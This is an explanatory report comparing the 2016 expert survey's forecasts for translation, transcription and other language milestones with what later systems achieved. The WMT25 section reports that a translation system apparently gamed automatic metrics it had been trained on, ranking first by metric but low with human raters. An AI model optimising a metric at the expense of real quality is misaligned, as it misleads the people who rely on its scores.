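# How the 2016 AI expert survey's forecasts for language and creative tasks compare with what language models did

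## What the 2016 survey asked about language and creative work

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of questionnaires in which artificial intelligence researchers estimate when machines will reach particular abilities. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the first one in 2016 with colleagues at Oxford and Yale. It asked first about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and later about 32 much narrower tasks, which the organisers called milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and assembling a LEGO set. Thirteen of the 32 involve language or creative work, including translation, transcribing speech, reading aloud, telephone banking, answering questions, a school history essay, pop songs and a bestselling novel. Many of the dates that researchers gave for these have now passed, and large language models have been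 developed since the survey.

### Who answered

The organisers wrote to researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted (21%) replied, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, and the questions took about twelve minutes. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, every tenth respondent received $250.

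To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up a random sample of 399 researchers who had not replied. The non-respondents had more citations on average than the respondents (about 4,530 against 2,740) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6), differences that Grace and colleagues call small. Neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected machines to outdo people at everything, so the respondents' lower seniority probably matters little for the milestones too, though nobody checked that directly.

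The small number of respondents per milestone is a bigger limitation. To keep the survey short, the organisers showed each respondent four milestones picked at random from the 32, so between 24 and 52 people forecast each one. Among the thirteen, the number ranged from 27 (the novel) to 47 (questions without a definite answer). The selection also ignored respondents' specialties, so a translation specialist was no more likely than a computer vision specialist to be asked about translation.

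### What the organisers asked

Respondents estimated when each milestone would become feasible. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once at least one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were asked to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

Under this definition, a milestone can be feasible even if no lab has chosen to build it, so there may be no product on sale or public demonstration. If a task becomes feasible in June 2026, a working system might not exist until June 2027. Feasibility depends only on what the best-resourced labs could do, so a task can be feasible even if a university group or a typical company couldn't manage it.

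The question came in two forms. The fixed-probabilities form asked in how many years the milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years form asked how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's methods section gives the middle value as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.) The organisers gave roughly half the respondents the first form and the rest the second.

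Consistent answers to the two forms would lie on the same curve. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of a machine-written hit song within ten years should answer 50% when asked how likely it is within ten years. The table shows that respondents as a group did not answer this way. The medians come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the number of respondents and the aggregate date come from Grace and colleagues. The aggregate date, which pools the two forms, is their paper's headline figure.

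| Milestone | What the system must do | Respondents | Fixed-probabilities medians: years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Fixed-years median: chance within 10 years | Aggregate date (years from 2016) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly discovered language | Translate a text as well as a team of human experts, from one document that exists in both languages | 35 | 10 / 20 / 50 | 20% | 2033 (16.6) |
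| Speech from subtitles | Translate speech in a new language, given only subtitled films in it | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 30% | 2026 (10) |
| Translation | Match a fluent bilingual with no training in translation, for most texts and most popular languages | 42 | 3 / 7 / 15 | 50% | 2024 (8) |
| Phone banking | Serve customers as well as human operators, without annoying them more | 31 | 3 / 6 / 10 | 40% | 2024 (8.2) |
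| Transcription | Match a typical human on varied accents in a noisy place | 33 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 65% | 2024 (7.8) |
| Reading aloud | Make a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor | 43 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% | 2025 (9) |
| Factoid questions | Beat a subject expert who has internet access on easily searched facts | 46 | 3 / 5 / 10 | 50% | 2023 (7.2) |
| Open-ended factual questions | Beat the same kind of expert on easily searched questions that need an explanation | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% | 2026 (9.8) |
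| Questions without a definite answer | Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 47 | 4 / 10 / 17.5 | 40% | 2026 (10) |
| History essay | Write a high-school essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 2 / 7 / 15 | 25% | 2026 (9.6) |
| Top-40 song | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | 38 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 27.5% | 2027 (11.4) |
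| Song by a known artist | Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by, say, Taylor Swift | 41 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 60% | 2027 (10.8) |
| Bestselling novel | Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 27 | 10 / 30 / 50 | 1% | 2049 (33) |

Most of the descriptions name a person or group that the machine must match. This is a "typical human" for transcription, an amateur for ordinary translation, and a team of experts for the newly discovered language. The hit song and the novel must reach a sales chart instead.

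### Three forecasts for one essay

Forecasts for the history essay varied widely with the form of the question. Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form gave it an even chance within 7 years, or by 2023. Those who got the fixed-years form gave it a 25% chance within 10 years, and their median reached 50% only at the 20-year point, in 2036. The paper's pooled figure is 9.6 years, which Grace and colleagues round to 2026 in their abstract. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay on the survey, Alexander used the 2023 date and called the forecast exactly right. Judged by the fixed-years form, the same researchers' forecast would have been thirteen years too late.

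If the forms split the 42 respondents evenly, each of those two medians comes from about twenty people. Chance could explain some of the gap, but not the general pattern. Of all 32 milestones, Grace (2017) counted 28 that the median respondent gave at least a 50% chance within ten years on the fixed-probabilities form, and 16 on the fixed-years form. Among the thirteen language and creative milestones, the counts are 11 and 6. Phone banking has the widest gap, with a 90% chance within ten years on one form and 40% on the other.

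At the ten-year point, respondents given the fixed-years form were more pessimistic than those given the other form on eight of the thirteen tasks and matched them on two. They were more optimistic on three: the newly discovered language, transcription and the song by a known artist.

There is no good reason to treat either form as closer to what researchers thought. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate, so they averaged over both. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the same 32 tasks to a larger group in 2023, and in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) they still did not know which form was more accurate.

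The answers also look like quick guesses. In the fixed-probabilities column, seven of the thirteen milestones are given a 50% chance at exactly ten years, and most of the other entries are multiples of five. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. A median of 10 years for a pop song plausibly means only that respondents thought it would take a while but expected to see it.

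### How the paper gets one date

Grace and colleagues computed the 9.6-year figure for the essay in three steps. It is not any respondent's answer or the median of respondents' answers.

They first turned each respondent's three answers into a smooth curve. Each answer is a pair, a number of years $t_j$ and a probability $p_j$, whichever of the two the form had fixed in advance. Grace and colleagues assumed that respondent $i$'s beliefs follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. The chance that the milestone is feasible by year $t$ is then

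$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} x^{k_i - 1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $k_i$ sets the shape of the curve and $\theta_i$ stretches it along the time axis. They picked the $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ that make the sum of squared misses, $\sum_j (p_j - F_i(t_j))^2$, as small as possible.

Next they averaged the curves of all $N$ respondents to a milestone, from both forms, year by year:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

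The aggregate date is the year when this averaged curve reaches 50%. The paper's table heads the column "median", which is easy to misread. AI Impacts explains in its notes on the paper that the word refers to this 50% point.

The aggregate date can differ greatly from the middle respondent's when people disagree. Suppose five respondents give a milestone a 6%, 15%, 35%, 95% and 99% chance of being reached within ten years. The two highest forecasts raise the average to 50%, so the aggregate date is ten years away, even though the middle respondent gives the milestone only a 35% chance by then.

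The curve-fitting also loses some of the information in the answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three answers, so the curve often can't pass through all of them. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the worst fits match two answers closely and barely reflect the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. More flexible curves barely changed the aggregate. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean changed it considerably more, and he was unsure which is right. His tests covered the broad questions about human-level AI, so they are only indirect evidence on how robust the essay's 9.6-year figure is.

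The aggregate forecasts for nine of the thirteen milestones fell within ten years. The exceptions were the newly discovered language, the two songs and the novel, though the forecasts for the songs were only about a year past that mark.

### Language models

Most of what follows is about language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. To do that well across billions of pages, a network has to learn grammar, facts, writing styles and some ability to translate. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

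None of the well-known language models existed when respondents answered the 2016 survey. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was much larger and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational version, to the public in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By October 2026 the leading models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

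The 2016 questionnaire lists translation, question answering and essay writing as separate problems, which was a natural way to see them at the time. A single language model can attempt all of them, so one development can settle several milestones within a year or two. Getting five such milestones right or wrong together is weaker evidence about the forecasters than five unrelated successes or failures would be.

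### When a milestone counts as met

The definition of "feasible" makes the forecasts hard to check, because outsiders can't observe what a lab could do within a year. Levermore (2023), who graded the 32 milestones early that year, counted only what labs had achieved in public. He pointed out that this is conservative, because a milestone can be feasible without anyone having achieved it.

The survey's milestones can be read strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, a milestone is met only if a system has publicly satisfied every clause of its description. On the lenient reading, it is met if public results make it more likely than not that a leading lab could satisfy the description within a year. The lenient reading is closer to what respondents were asked to forecast, but it leaves more to the grader's judgement. The strict reading is easier to check, but a milestone can go unmet just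 because nobody took a required measurement. For example, a bank's telephone system might be excellent and still not meet the phone-banking milestone because nobody had measured whether it annoys customers more than human operators do.

Each of the thirteen cases therefore ends with two verdicts, one for each reading. Each verdict includes the earliest date when the evidence was sufficient, if it ever was, and the status at the ten-year mark in mid-2026. The fixed-years answers can't be scored before then, because a respondent who gave the essay a 25% chance within ten years made no claim about 2023. The mid-2026 cutoff is slightly unfair to the strict reading, since a task that only became feasible in early 2026 could still be a year away from a public demonstration.

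## Machine translation

Three of the thirteen milestones concern translation. The best documented is ordinary translation, which respondents expected by 2024. The system has to match an untrained bilingual on most types of text and in most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The milestones for speech in subtitled films (2026) and for a newly discovered language (2033) instead test whether a machine can pick up a language from very limited material. When Levermore graded the survey in early 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, he judged that labs had publicly achieved none of the three.

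### How researchers measure a translation

The cheapest way to evaluate a translation is with an automatic metric. BLEU, the traditional one, counts how many short runs of words in the machine's output also occur in a human reference translation, and chrF does the same with runs of characters. A good translation that uses different words from the reference scores badly on both. Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and some evaluators now ask a large language model to grade the translation.

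Developers can train systems to score well on automatic metrics, so high scores are poor evidence that a system has reached a milestone. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual shared task in which teams translate the same unseen texts. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the organisers' automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suspect that the difference came from the system's training, in which the developers had used similar metrics as a reward. The gap was largest for Egyptian Arabic, where the system ranked first automatically but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, and some metrics don't measure whether a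 translation is in the right language.

Human ratings are better, but they vary with the method and the rater. In direct assessment, the older method, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional marks every error, assigns it a category (such as mistranslation or grammar) and calls it minor or major. The score is then a weighted count. One common weighting is

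$$\text{penalty} = n_{\text{minor}} + 3\,n_{\text{major}}$$

so lower is better. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT has used for most language pairs since 2024, combines the two. The rater marks minor and major errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100 with those errors fresh in mind.

The result can depend on who rates the translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators use MQM to rate output from systems in WMT's 2020 contest. Their ratings put human translations first by a large margin and correlated poorly with WMT's own ratings, which for Chinese to English came from crowd workers. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists the MQM scores on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. For Chinese to English, two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03. For English to German, three human translations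 scored between 0.75 and 1.41, and the best machine scored 2.02.

The amount of text raters see also matters. A sentence can look fine alone but be wrong in the context of its article, for instance because the translator translated a name differently in an earlier paragraph. Raters who see only isolated sentences can't catch such errors.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

All of these issues came up in a dispute that began less than two years after the survey. In March 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its system matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news, using the test set from WMT's 2017 contest. If that had held up, it would have exceeded what the milestone requires for this one language pair and type of text, because the milestone's standard is an amateur translator.

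Two groups re-evaluated the claim within months. Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that part of the "Chinese" test text had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, so translating it back is easier. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better. Toral's group also found that professional translators told human from machine output more reliably than non-experts. Samuel Läubli and colleagues found that professionals preferred the human version more strongly when judging whole documents than when judging isolated sentences.

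In 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context* also found, with newer systems, that professionals can tell human from machine translation when the evaluation is careful. WMT has since adopted the main lessons. Its recent test texts were all originally written in the source language, raters see paragraphs in context, and most raters are professional translators or linguists.

The dispute established that machines had not matched professionals by 2018 or 2020. But a system could translate worse than a professional and still match a bilingual person who isn't a trained translator. None of these studies included such people, so they don't settle whether the milestone had been met.

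### GPT-4 against junior, medium and senior translators

For *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators*, the test whose human comparison group comes closest to the milestone's, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) hired translators at three skill levels from a Chinese translation company. A junior could be a graduate student of the target language with one or two years in the industry, and a medium-level translator might have three to five years. A senior needed at least ten years, a certificate and near-perfect scores on the company's quarterly assessments. The researchers barred all of them from using machine translation.

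The humans and two models translated 1,600 sentences between English and Chinese, English and Russian, and Chinese and Hindi. The models were a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and SeamlessM4T, a conventional translation model from Meta. The sentences came from news and other general text, technology and biomedicine. Two experts marked the errors without knowing who had produced which translation, and two more reviewed their marks. The table gives the average error scores, where lower is better. The Chinese–English columns average both directions and count each major error three times.

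| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors | Chinese–English accuracy errors | Chinese–English fluency errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeamlessM4T | 29.52 | 17.35 | 129.19 | 55.46 |
| GPT-4 | 20.43 | 3.71 | 29.57 | 34.98 |
| Junior | 18.19 | 3.27 | 35.99 | 34.18 |
| Medium | 20.19 | 3.30 | 37.59 | 23.04 |
| Senior | 12.04 | 1.83 | 12.40 | 7.60 |

GPT-4 made slightly more errors overall than junior translators and about twice as many major errors as senior translators. The conventional model was competitive only between English and Russian, while GPT-4 performed near the level of junior or mid-level translators in all three language pairs.

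GPT-4 also made different mistakes from the human translators. It translated too literally, turning the name of a Chinese games company into "Giant Network Group", where the human translator used the real English name, Giant Interactive Group. Human translators sometimes filled gaps with guesses, and one took a sportsman "entering his 2nd year" to be two years old.

The exact ranking is uncertain for several reasons. The texts were single sentences, so the test could not detect the cross-sentence errors that decided the 2018 dispute. Agreement between annotators was modest, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an earlier trial with 40 pairs of translations, six experts preferred GPT-4's version 15.5 times on average, but only one of the six had a statistically significant preference for the human version. Medium-level translators also made no fewer total errors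 than juniors, so the scores can't be extrapolated to estimate how an untrained bilingual would do, though it would be surprising if one beat a junior professional.

### The WMT contests of 2024 and 2025

WMT's contests cover more languages and use longer texts. In 2024 the organisers collected translations for 11 language pairs from 28 teams, eight large language models and four online services. The texts were mostly recent news, fiction, social media posts and transcripts of online videos, in roughly equal amounts. Professional agencies produced the human translations.

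Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation finished in the winning cluster, the top group of entries that statistical tests could not cleanly separate, for 7 of the 11 language pairs. For one of the other four, English to Hindi, the organisers knew that the human translation was poor. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system overall and won nine pairs. The best systems' English-to-Spanish output was close to flawless. The paper's subtitle, "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", fairly summarises how the systems compared with professional translators.

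The organisers then made the 2025 test harder by using a model to estimate how difficult texts were to translate and keeping the hardest news articles, posts and video transcripts. Even so, human translations reached the winning cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, alone or tied, in 14 of 16 pairs and matched or beat the human translation in 10.

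The table gives the 2025 ESA scores, out of 100, for translation from English into eight languages, including the three in the milestone. Agreement is the correlation between raters' scores on texts they all rated.

| Into | Human translation | Best machine | Raters | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 39 | 0.23 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | not available |
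| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3 | 0.96 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6 | 0.36 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 | 0.64 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5 | 0.69 |

Algharb, a fine-tuned version of an open model with only 14 billion parameters, beat the human translation into Chinese. Professionals scored the translations into Korean with MQM, and the human translation, Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT were statistically tied.

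These results put the best machines in the range of commissioned professional work for widely used languages, but they don't show that machines have overtaken good translators. The Czech result comes from one rater, and the many raters for Chinese and Japanese agreed with each other only weakly. The human translations also vary in quality, because a different sponsor paid for each language pair and several agencies did the work. The Russian translation had the lowest average score on an automatic quality check, so Gemini's 13-point lead there is partly due to a weak human translation. Kocmi, who leads the contest, told Slator, a trade publication, that human translators work under fatigue and time pressure, and that claims of human parity are unreliable.

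The organisers looked more closely at the English-to-Serbian result, where the official raters had sometimes marked correct passages as errors. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator re-marked 40 documents. Gemini still beat the human translation on both score and error rate, but the researcher marked about 4.2% of the human's words as exceptionally natural, against roughly 3.5% of Gemini's. Counting errors as ESA does may miss some of what makes a translation good. Literary texts got the highest scores of any type in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that an error-free translation can score well without capturing the author's voice.

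The 2026 contest comes too late for the ten-year mark, because WMT (2026) has scheduled the conference for 28 and 29 October. The contest may also be less useful for judging this milestone. According to WMT, any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or software has selected, so the contest can rank machines but can't compare them with an independent human translator.

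### Has ordinary translation been met?

The milestone compares machines with an untrained bilingual, while Yan's group and the WMT organisers compared them with professionals. Matching a professional should be harder, so their results also apply to the milestone if professionals translate at least as well as amateurs. That assumption is safe for contracts or medical leaflets, but a little less safe for a chat between friends, where an agency translator in a hurry might do no better than a fluent native speaker.

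WMT's coverage was also limited. Its raters scored translations into 16 languages over the two years, including Spanish, German, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. All were from English, Czech or Japanese, and none were into English, French or Portuguese. The organisers avoided specialist text such as patents, because raters would have needed expert knowledge to score it. Yan's study fills some of these gaps by including translation into English and texts on technology and biomedicine.

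On the lenient reading, the milestone was met by November 2024, when Yan's study and the 2024 WMT results both appeared. Both showed models of the time performing near or above the level of junior professionals across quite different languages, and the milestone required a leading lab only to beat an amateur. Neither covered Arabic, but in the 2025 contest GPT-4.1 scored within 1.5 points of the professional translation into Egyptian Arabic. The aggregate forecast of 2024 was therefore about right, and the milestone counts as met at the ten-year mark. Yan's group tested a model from November 2023, so the milestone was probably feasible somewhat before the evidence appeared.

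On the strict reading, the milestone remained unmet in mid-2026. Neither Yan's study nor the WMT contests compared machines with untrained bilinguals, and together they omit several of the most popular languages. Even if professionals were accepted as a stand-in for amateurs, those languages would still be missing. The missing comparison with amateurs looks cheap to run, since someone could pay a few dozen untrained bilinguals to translate a WMT test set and add their translations to those being rated.

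### A newly discovered language

This milestone, modelled on the Rosetta Stone, requires a system to translate a new text into English as well as a team of experts would, using only one bilingual document. The description specifies that every word of the text appears in that document, but also that the language is difficult.

A truly new language is hard to find, so researchers have used an obscure one, Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate. The models had essentially never seen the language in training, so their knowledge of it came from the material in their input. For comparison, a person with no earlier knowledge of Kalamang learned it from the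 same material and took the same test.

The human learner outscored the best model in both directions on chrF, which runs from 0 to 100. From Kalamang into English, the learner scored 51.6 and the model 44.7. From English into Kalamang, the learner scored 57.0 and the model 45.8. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the same learner. It was still clearly behind when translating into English, the direction the milestone concerns.

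In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the initial interpretation of these results, that a model could read a grammar and apply its rules as a student would. They split the book into its translated example sentences and its explanations of the grammar, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They found a similar pattern for Nepali and Guarani. A small conventional translation model, fine-tuned on the Kalamang sentence pairs alone, did about as well as a language model with the book.

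A Rosetta Stone contains parallel text and no explanations, so a machine attempting the milestone would lose little by going without the grammar. But the models were learning from matched sentences, much as translation software long has, and a single document may not contain enough of them. A team of experts would presumably work out the language's rules and apply them to sentences unlike any in the document, which the models apparently did not do.

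The Kalamang test was easier than the milestone in most respects. The models got a word list and hundreds of pages written by a linguist, and were compared with one learner instead of a team of experts, but they still did worse than the learner when translating into English. Models also struggled in the 2025 WMT contest with Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania that has little data. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. The best system scored 9.8 out of 100, but the professional translation scored only 9.6 and the four raters hardly agreed with each other, so the test was flawed as well as the machine translations. Gemini scored 94.9 for Bhojpuri, which also has few translated texts but is closely related to Hindi.

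The milestone was unmet at the ten-year mark on both the strict and lenient readings. The strict verdict is clear, since no system in these experiments worked from a single bilingual document or matched a team of experts. The lenient verdict is less certain, because the Kalamang results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the best 2026 models are far better at the long chains of reasoning that decipherment needs. Respondents asked for probabilities at fixed years gave this milestone only a 20% chance by 2026, so the outcome is consistent with their forecast.

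### Speech from subtitled films

This milestone requires a system to learn to translate speech in a new language using unlimited films "with subtitles in the new language", and the system may also use ordinary training data for other languages. The description is ambiguous because Grace and colleagues don't specify what language the actors speak. If the actors speak the new language, the films provide speech with a transcript but no translation. If the actors speak English, the subtitles are a translation, but the films contain no speech in the new language. The first reading makes more sense, because a system could hardly learn to understand a spoken language without recordings of it.

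The description also sets no standard of quality. It names no comparator at all, so a rough translation might count.

The first version of the task has two parts. The system has to learn to transcribe the language from captioned audio, which is how developers commonly train speech recognition. It then has to learn what the words mean without any translated text. This can work because words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts across languages. For example, the word for "dog" tends to occur near the words for "bark" and "leash". A model that learns these patterns in two languages can match them up. It can then translate a sentence into the other language and back, and train itself to recover the original. In 2022 Google added 24 languages to Google Translate using models trained on translations between other languages and only monolingual text in the new ones.

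In 2023, Eliya Nachmani and other Google researchers trained a speech translation system called Translatotron 3 on Spanish speech with Spanish transcripts and English speech with English transcripts, with no translations between the two. It beat a pipeline of separate models by about 18 BLEU points on one synthetic test set. The test was easy in some ways, though, because Spanish and English are related, the speech was computer-generated, and the researchers didn't use films.

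A lab trying to meet the milestone could use translated data for hundreds of other languages and unlimited captioned films, advantages that Nachmani's team did without. But it would have to keep the chosen language out of all its other training data. Commercial developers have no reason to do this, since leaving out a language only makes a product worse. That is probably why there is little evidence on the exact task.

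On the lenient reading, the milestone was met in 2023, three years before the aggregate forecast. This verdict is weaker than the one on ordinary translation because the milestone sets no quality standard and researchers demonstrated the methods under easier conditions. A grader who expected fluent translation of a language unrelated to any in the training data could reasonably judge the milestone unmet. On the strict reading, it was still unmet in mid-2026, because it requires a system that learns a new language from films, and Translatotron 3 learned from clean recordings and transcripts.

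## Transcribing speech, reading aloud and phone banking

One of the survey's milestones was transcribing speech with varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical human. Respondents expected AI to reach this milestone and the one for phone banking by 2024, and to read text aloud convincingly by 2025. In 2023, Levermore and Alexander both judged that AI had met the transcription milestone but not the other two.

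### Counting errors in a transcript

Researchers usually measure transcription by word error rate (WER). This is the smallest number of word changes that would turn the machine's transcript into the correct one, divided by the length of the correct one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. If a caller says "please send the new card to my old address", which is nine words, and the machine writes "please send a new card to old address now", it has replaced "the" with "a", dropped "my" and added "now". Its error rate is 3/9, or 33%.

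Word error rate counts every word alike, so dropping "not" raises it no more than dropping "the". It can also exceed 100%, because a machine can add any number of words. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, recorded a case in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, repeated itself so often that its error rate passed 2,100%. Counting punctuation raised the error rates of two of the seven recognisers they tested by about ten points, because those two don't write punctuation. A fair comparison between people and machines has to apply the same scoring rules to both.

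### Microsoft's claim of 2016

Microsoft claimed parity with human transcribers in October 2016, about four months after the survey closed. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of the company's system on two sets of recorded phone calls in English. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To measure human accuracy, the team added the recordings to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription firm, without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it.

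IBM researchers suspected that careful people would make fewer mistakes than this. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), they had three people from another firm transcribe the same calls. Each transcriber needed an estimated 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio, and a fourth person then checked the transcripts. The table gives the word error rates from both studies.

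| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's commercial transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system had matched professionals working at their normal pace, but on CallHome it was far behind professionals who took their time. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) describes IBM's procedure as more involved than its own, with more listening passes and access to the rest of the conversation. Human error rates depend partly on how carefully people transcribe. Earlier work that Xiong and colleagues cite found a similar spread on similar calls, with error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcripts and 9.6% for quick ones.

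The choice of professional matters little for the milestone, because a typical human is presumably worse than either group. The bigger problem is that the calls tested neither background noise nor a variety of accents. The systems also had an advantage on Switchboard because, as Saon and colleagues point out, 36 of its 40 test speakers appear in the training data.

Before the survey began, machines already made fewer errors than ordinary people when transcribing clean, carefully read speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that in a 2015 test on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.33%, compared with 5.83% for crowd workers. The milestone was therefore hard in 2016 because of noise and accents.

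### Whisper against human listeners

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on roughly 75 years of recorded speech, compared with 40 days for Meta's earlier system, wav2vec 2.0. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, reports that Whisper's best versions roughly match human accuracy and robustness on datasets OpenAI had not specifically trained it for.

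Several groups have since compared people and machines on the same degraded recordings. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to the milestone's wording in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*. They gave four speech recognisers recordings of people speaking a second language with background noise, and Whisper transcribed them as accurately as human listeners or better. Its transcripts often differed from the listeners', especially in heavier noise.

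Later that year Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners and speech recognition systems on sentences in steady static and in pub noise, some of them spoken through face masks. The listeners beat every system except the large version of Whisper. That version beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the two tied. Listeners who missed words tended to write down fragments, while Whisper was more likely to write a complete, grammatical sentence containing wrong information, an error that a reader may find harder to spot.

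The clearest win for machines comes from de Oliveira and colleagues, who had 20 people transcribe noisy recordings of English sentences read aloud, with unlimited pauses and replays. The people reached 85.6% word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate), compared with 94.1% for Whisper's large "Turbo" version and 95.0% for Parakeet, another recent recogniser. Every participant scored above 90% on clean recordings, so weak English probably doesn't explain the gap. The study didn't test accents.

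People still do better under some conditions. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) uses a clinical test for hearing loss, which measures how strong speech must be, relative to the noise, for a listener to catch half the words. On unpredictable American English sentences, the largest Whisper model performed like someone with mild hearing loss. On German speech in echoing rooms, the model needed speech at least 5.9 decibels stronger than people did, or about four times as powerful. Hoffner and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the model could beat people with normal hearing on American English in a room without echo.

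In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a study of Arabic speech in noise, sighted listeners also did slightly better than Whisper. Their error rate, counting missing, wrong and extra words, was 37%, compared with 44% for Whisper and 21% for blind listeners. *Accented sentence and word recognition* compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers and found that people were better at recognising single words cut out of their sentences. Whisper seems to do worse than people where its training helps least, such as in languages with less data or when a word has no context.

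### Distant microphones and different speakers

A smart speaker or a conference microphone may be several metres from the person talking, so it picks up echoes and other noise. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded 15 people, 13 of them non-native English speakers, and simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The 15 leading systems, all with publicly released models, had an average word error rate of 4.4% on the original close recordings. The average rose to 10.1% in the simulated rooms with light noise and 41.3% with heavy noise, where the best system's error rate was 28.4%. Error rates were one to three percentage points higher when the talker moved around.

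The simulation seems realistic enough, since the same systems had an average error rate of 29.0% in a real office and 27.7% in a simulated copy of it. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) found that echo alone added between 2.31 and 15.50 percentage points to the error rate, with smaller increases for larger Whisper models.

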